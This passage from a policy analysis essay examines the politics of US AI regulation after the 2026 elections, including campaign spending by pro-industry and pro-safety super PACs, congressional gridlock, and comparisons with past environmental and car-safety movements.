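The clearest result in Congress so far is an argument over who will be in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, said in October that he might create a select committee, a special panel for one subject. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said what he wants. A single committee could build up expert staff and work on AI for years, but it would also give the industry a single group of legislators to lobby.

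Two Democrats and a Republican will lead the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators, so it can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the House floor.

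The new majorities are also too small to pass a contested law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republicans. Trump will be president for the whole of the next Congress, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

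### The money on both sides

Much of the election spending on AI went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it raised $125 million from donors including Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up Public First Action to support stricter rules. It raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

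Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races undecided at the time of the count. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it was better at winning elections, because a group can raise its win rate by backing likely winners without affecting any results. According to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Leading the Future gave most of its money to people who were already likely to win, and most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost.

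Campaign spending did not reliably win elections for either side. In the largest direct contest, a Manhattan primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. In November, industry committees spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

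Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, thinks Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten legislators out of supporting AI rules. A count of election winners wouldn't show whether that worked, because a frightened legislator would never introduce the bill. But the attack on Bores also mobilised AI safety advocates against the group and led to the employee protests that cost it Brockman's second donation.

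Campaign spending didn't guarantee a candidate's loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The industry group Leading the Future could have as much as $71 million left from the sum in the Scripps report, before subtracting its running costs. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* says the group plans to spend again in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, has promised to oppose candidates the industry supports.

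### Why the pressure might last

Downs described an alarming event, a burst of concern and then a long decline. AI may keep producing alarming events. Suppose incidents serious enough for national news arrive at random, on average one every six months. The chance that a two-year Congress would pass without one is

e^−4 ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

If incidents came only once every two years on average, it would be 37%. These rates are invented, and people may get used to incidents that hurt nobody, as they have to data leaks. Still, a movement that gets a new reason to act every few months doesn't depend on voters remembering the last incident.

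The support also crosses party lines. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community. The law professor Nathaniel Persily said in the Newsweek discussion that the parties differed little in the places that voted to restrict data centres. Pew found in November 2025 that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

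The strongest reason to expect some regulation to last is that it already exists. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Ordinary legislation to preempt state laws would need 60 votes too. In 2025 the industry's allies tried to avoid that requirement with a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority, but Democrats will now control both houses until January 2029. If Congress does nothing, California's law stays in force and New York's takes effect in January. The administration can still challenge state laws in court and attach conditions to federal money, but the movement is now defending some existing laws, which is easier than passing new ones.

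### Why it might not

The same gridlock makes a strong federal law unlikely in the next two years unless Trump or many Republicans want one. State laws mostly require plans and reports, so a movement that only defends them will not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

AI could also become a partisan issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. A party with that advantage has a reason to prolong the dispute rather than compromise. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Democrats who already treat the election result as a mandate against technology billionaires. If Republicans conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause, a later Republican Congress may repeal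 whatever the Democrats pass. Republican co-sponsors are therefore worth some concessions, though Trahan may have to choose between keeping Obernolte's support and strengthening her bill.

The coalition may split when its members have to decide whether to support a specific law. A law requiring audits would satisfy Anthropic and disappoint PauseAI. Melnick found that businesses were usually the junior partners in environmental alliances, but the main political group for AI safety gets half its money from Anthropic, a frontier developer. If Anthropic stopped funding the group because it thought a bill went too far, or because it ran short of money, the group would have to find $40 million elsewhere or shrink.

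Technology may also outpace the movement. Eight years passed between *Silent Spring* and the Clean Air Act. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would need about 1.5 × 10^22 in eight years, far below every threshold in the American laws. But movements can succeed faster when the groundwork exists. Congress passed the car safety act ten months after Nader's book came out, because officials and legislators had been working on the problem for a decade. AI campaigners have had organisations since at least 2023, so ten months may be a better comparison than eight years.

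### Does popular pressure produce the wrong rules?

Reason calls the backlash against data centres a "moral panic". A county that refuses a data centre does nothing to make a frontier model safer, because the developer can train it elsewhere. The refusal also affects computing for other uses, such as hospital records and film streaming. A local moratorium would not have prevented the July break-in, and Hugging Face would not have learned of it any sooner. After the election Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, which suggests he expects some to try.

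Mills reports that some people in Cygnal's focus groups apparently wondered whether data centres would be used to spy on them. Others, given a list of useful services, said those already worked fine. If legislators simply do what such voters ask, they may block useful computing and leave the dangerous part unregulated. Germany's nuclear phase-out and the delays to golden rice are examples of public fear doing harm.

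Voters in these contests were mostly deciding whether to accept noise, water use and possibly higher bills for somebody else's benefit, rather than trying to make frontier AI safe. These are ordinary externalities, and neighbors know a good deal about them. Persily warned against dismissing their objections as irrational. Their refusal can still be bad for the country, but a developer could respond by paying for the extra electricity or sharing more of the profits.

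Voters rarely write the details of a law. The 1969 oil spill led to limits on car exhaust, and mad cow disease led to restrictions on modified crops, even though the events were unrelated to what was restricted. In both cases, people who already had a plan used the public's alarm to get it passed, and the result was only as good as the plan. Legislators working on AI can choose between plans, and the FRONTIER Act is a much better use of public anger than a ban on data centers. The risk is that the public will back a moratorium because it is easier to explain at a rally than an independent audit.

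### Which of the earlier conditions AI meets

| Condition in the earlier movements | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Organisations and a bill existed before the shock | Met. PauseAI was three years old by the July break-in, and the FRONTIER Act's first draft was a month old |
| Politicians gained by being stricter | Met for data centres; only beginning for frontier models |
| Courts could enforce clear duties, and outsiders could sue | Partly met for duties, mostly unmet for outsiders |
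| Expert staff had a lasting income | Partly met, with heavy dependence on Anthropic |
| Voters stayed on side after losing interest | Plausible, but too early to know |
| Some businesses were better off with the rules | Met for now |

Texas is the best example of politicians competing to be strict, much as Nixon and Muskie did over clean air. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only", promised a full moratorium and beat him. But no candidate seems to have won an important race by promising stricter audits of frontier models.

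Business support now extends beyond AI developers. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A law that required audits would also benefit licensed auditors, who would probably defend it, as car insurers defended airbags.

The largest gap is in enforcement. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that ignores its safety plan. The FRONTIER Act relies on auditors, the Commerce Department and attorneys general. A sympathetic official may enforce these laws well, but the next one may not, and campaigners could not sue a developer themselves for breaking its plan.

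Congress could let citizens sue, as it did in the Clean Air Act, but this would probably work less well for AI. American courts generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. People who lived near a smoky factory could usually do that, but someone who faces only a slightly higher chance of catastrophe because a developer skipped a test might lose before the judge considered whether the developer had broken the law.
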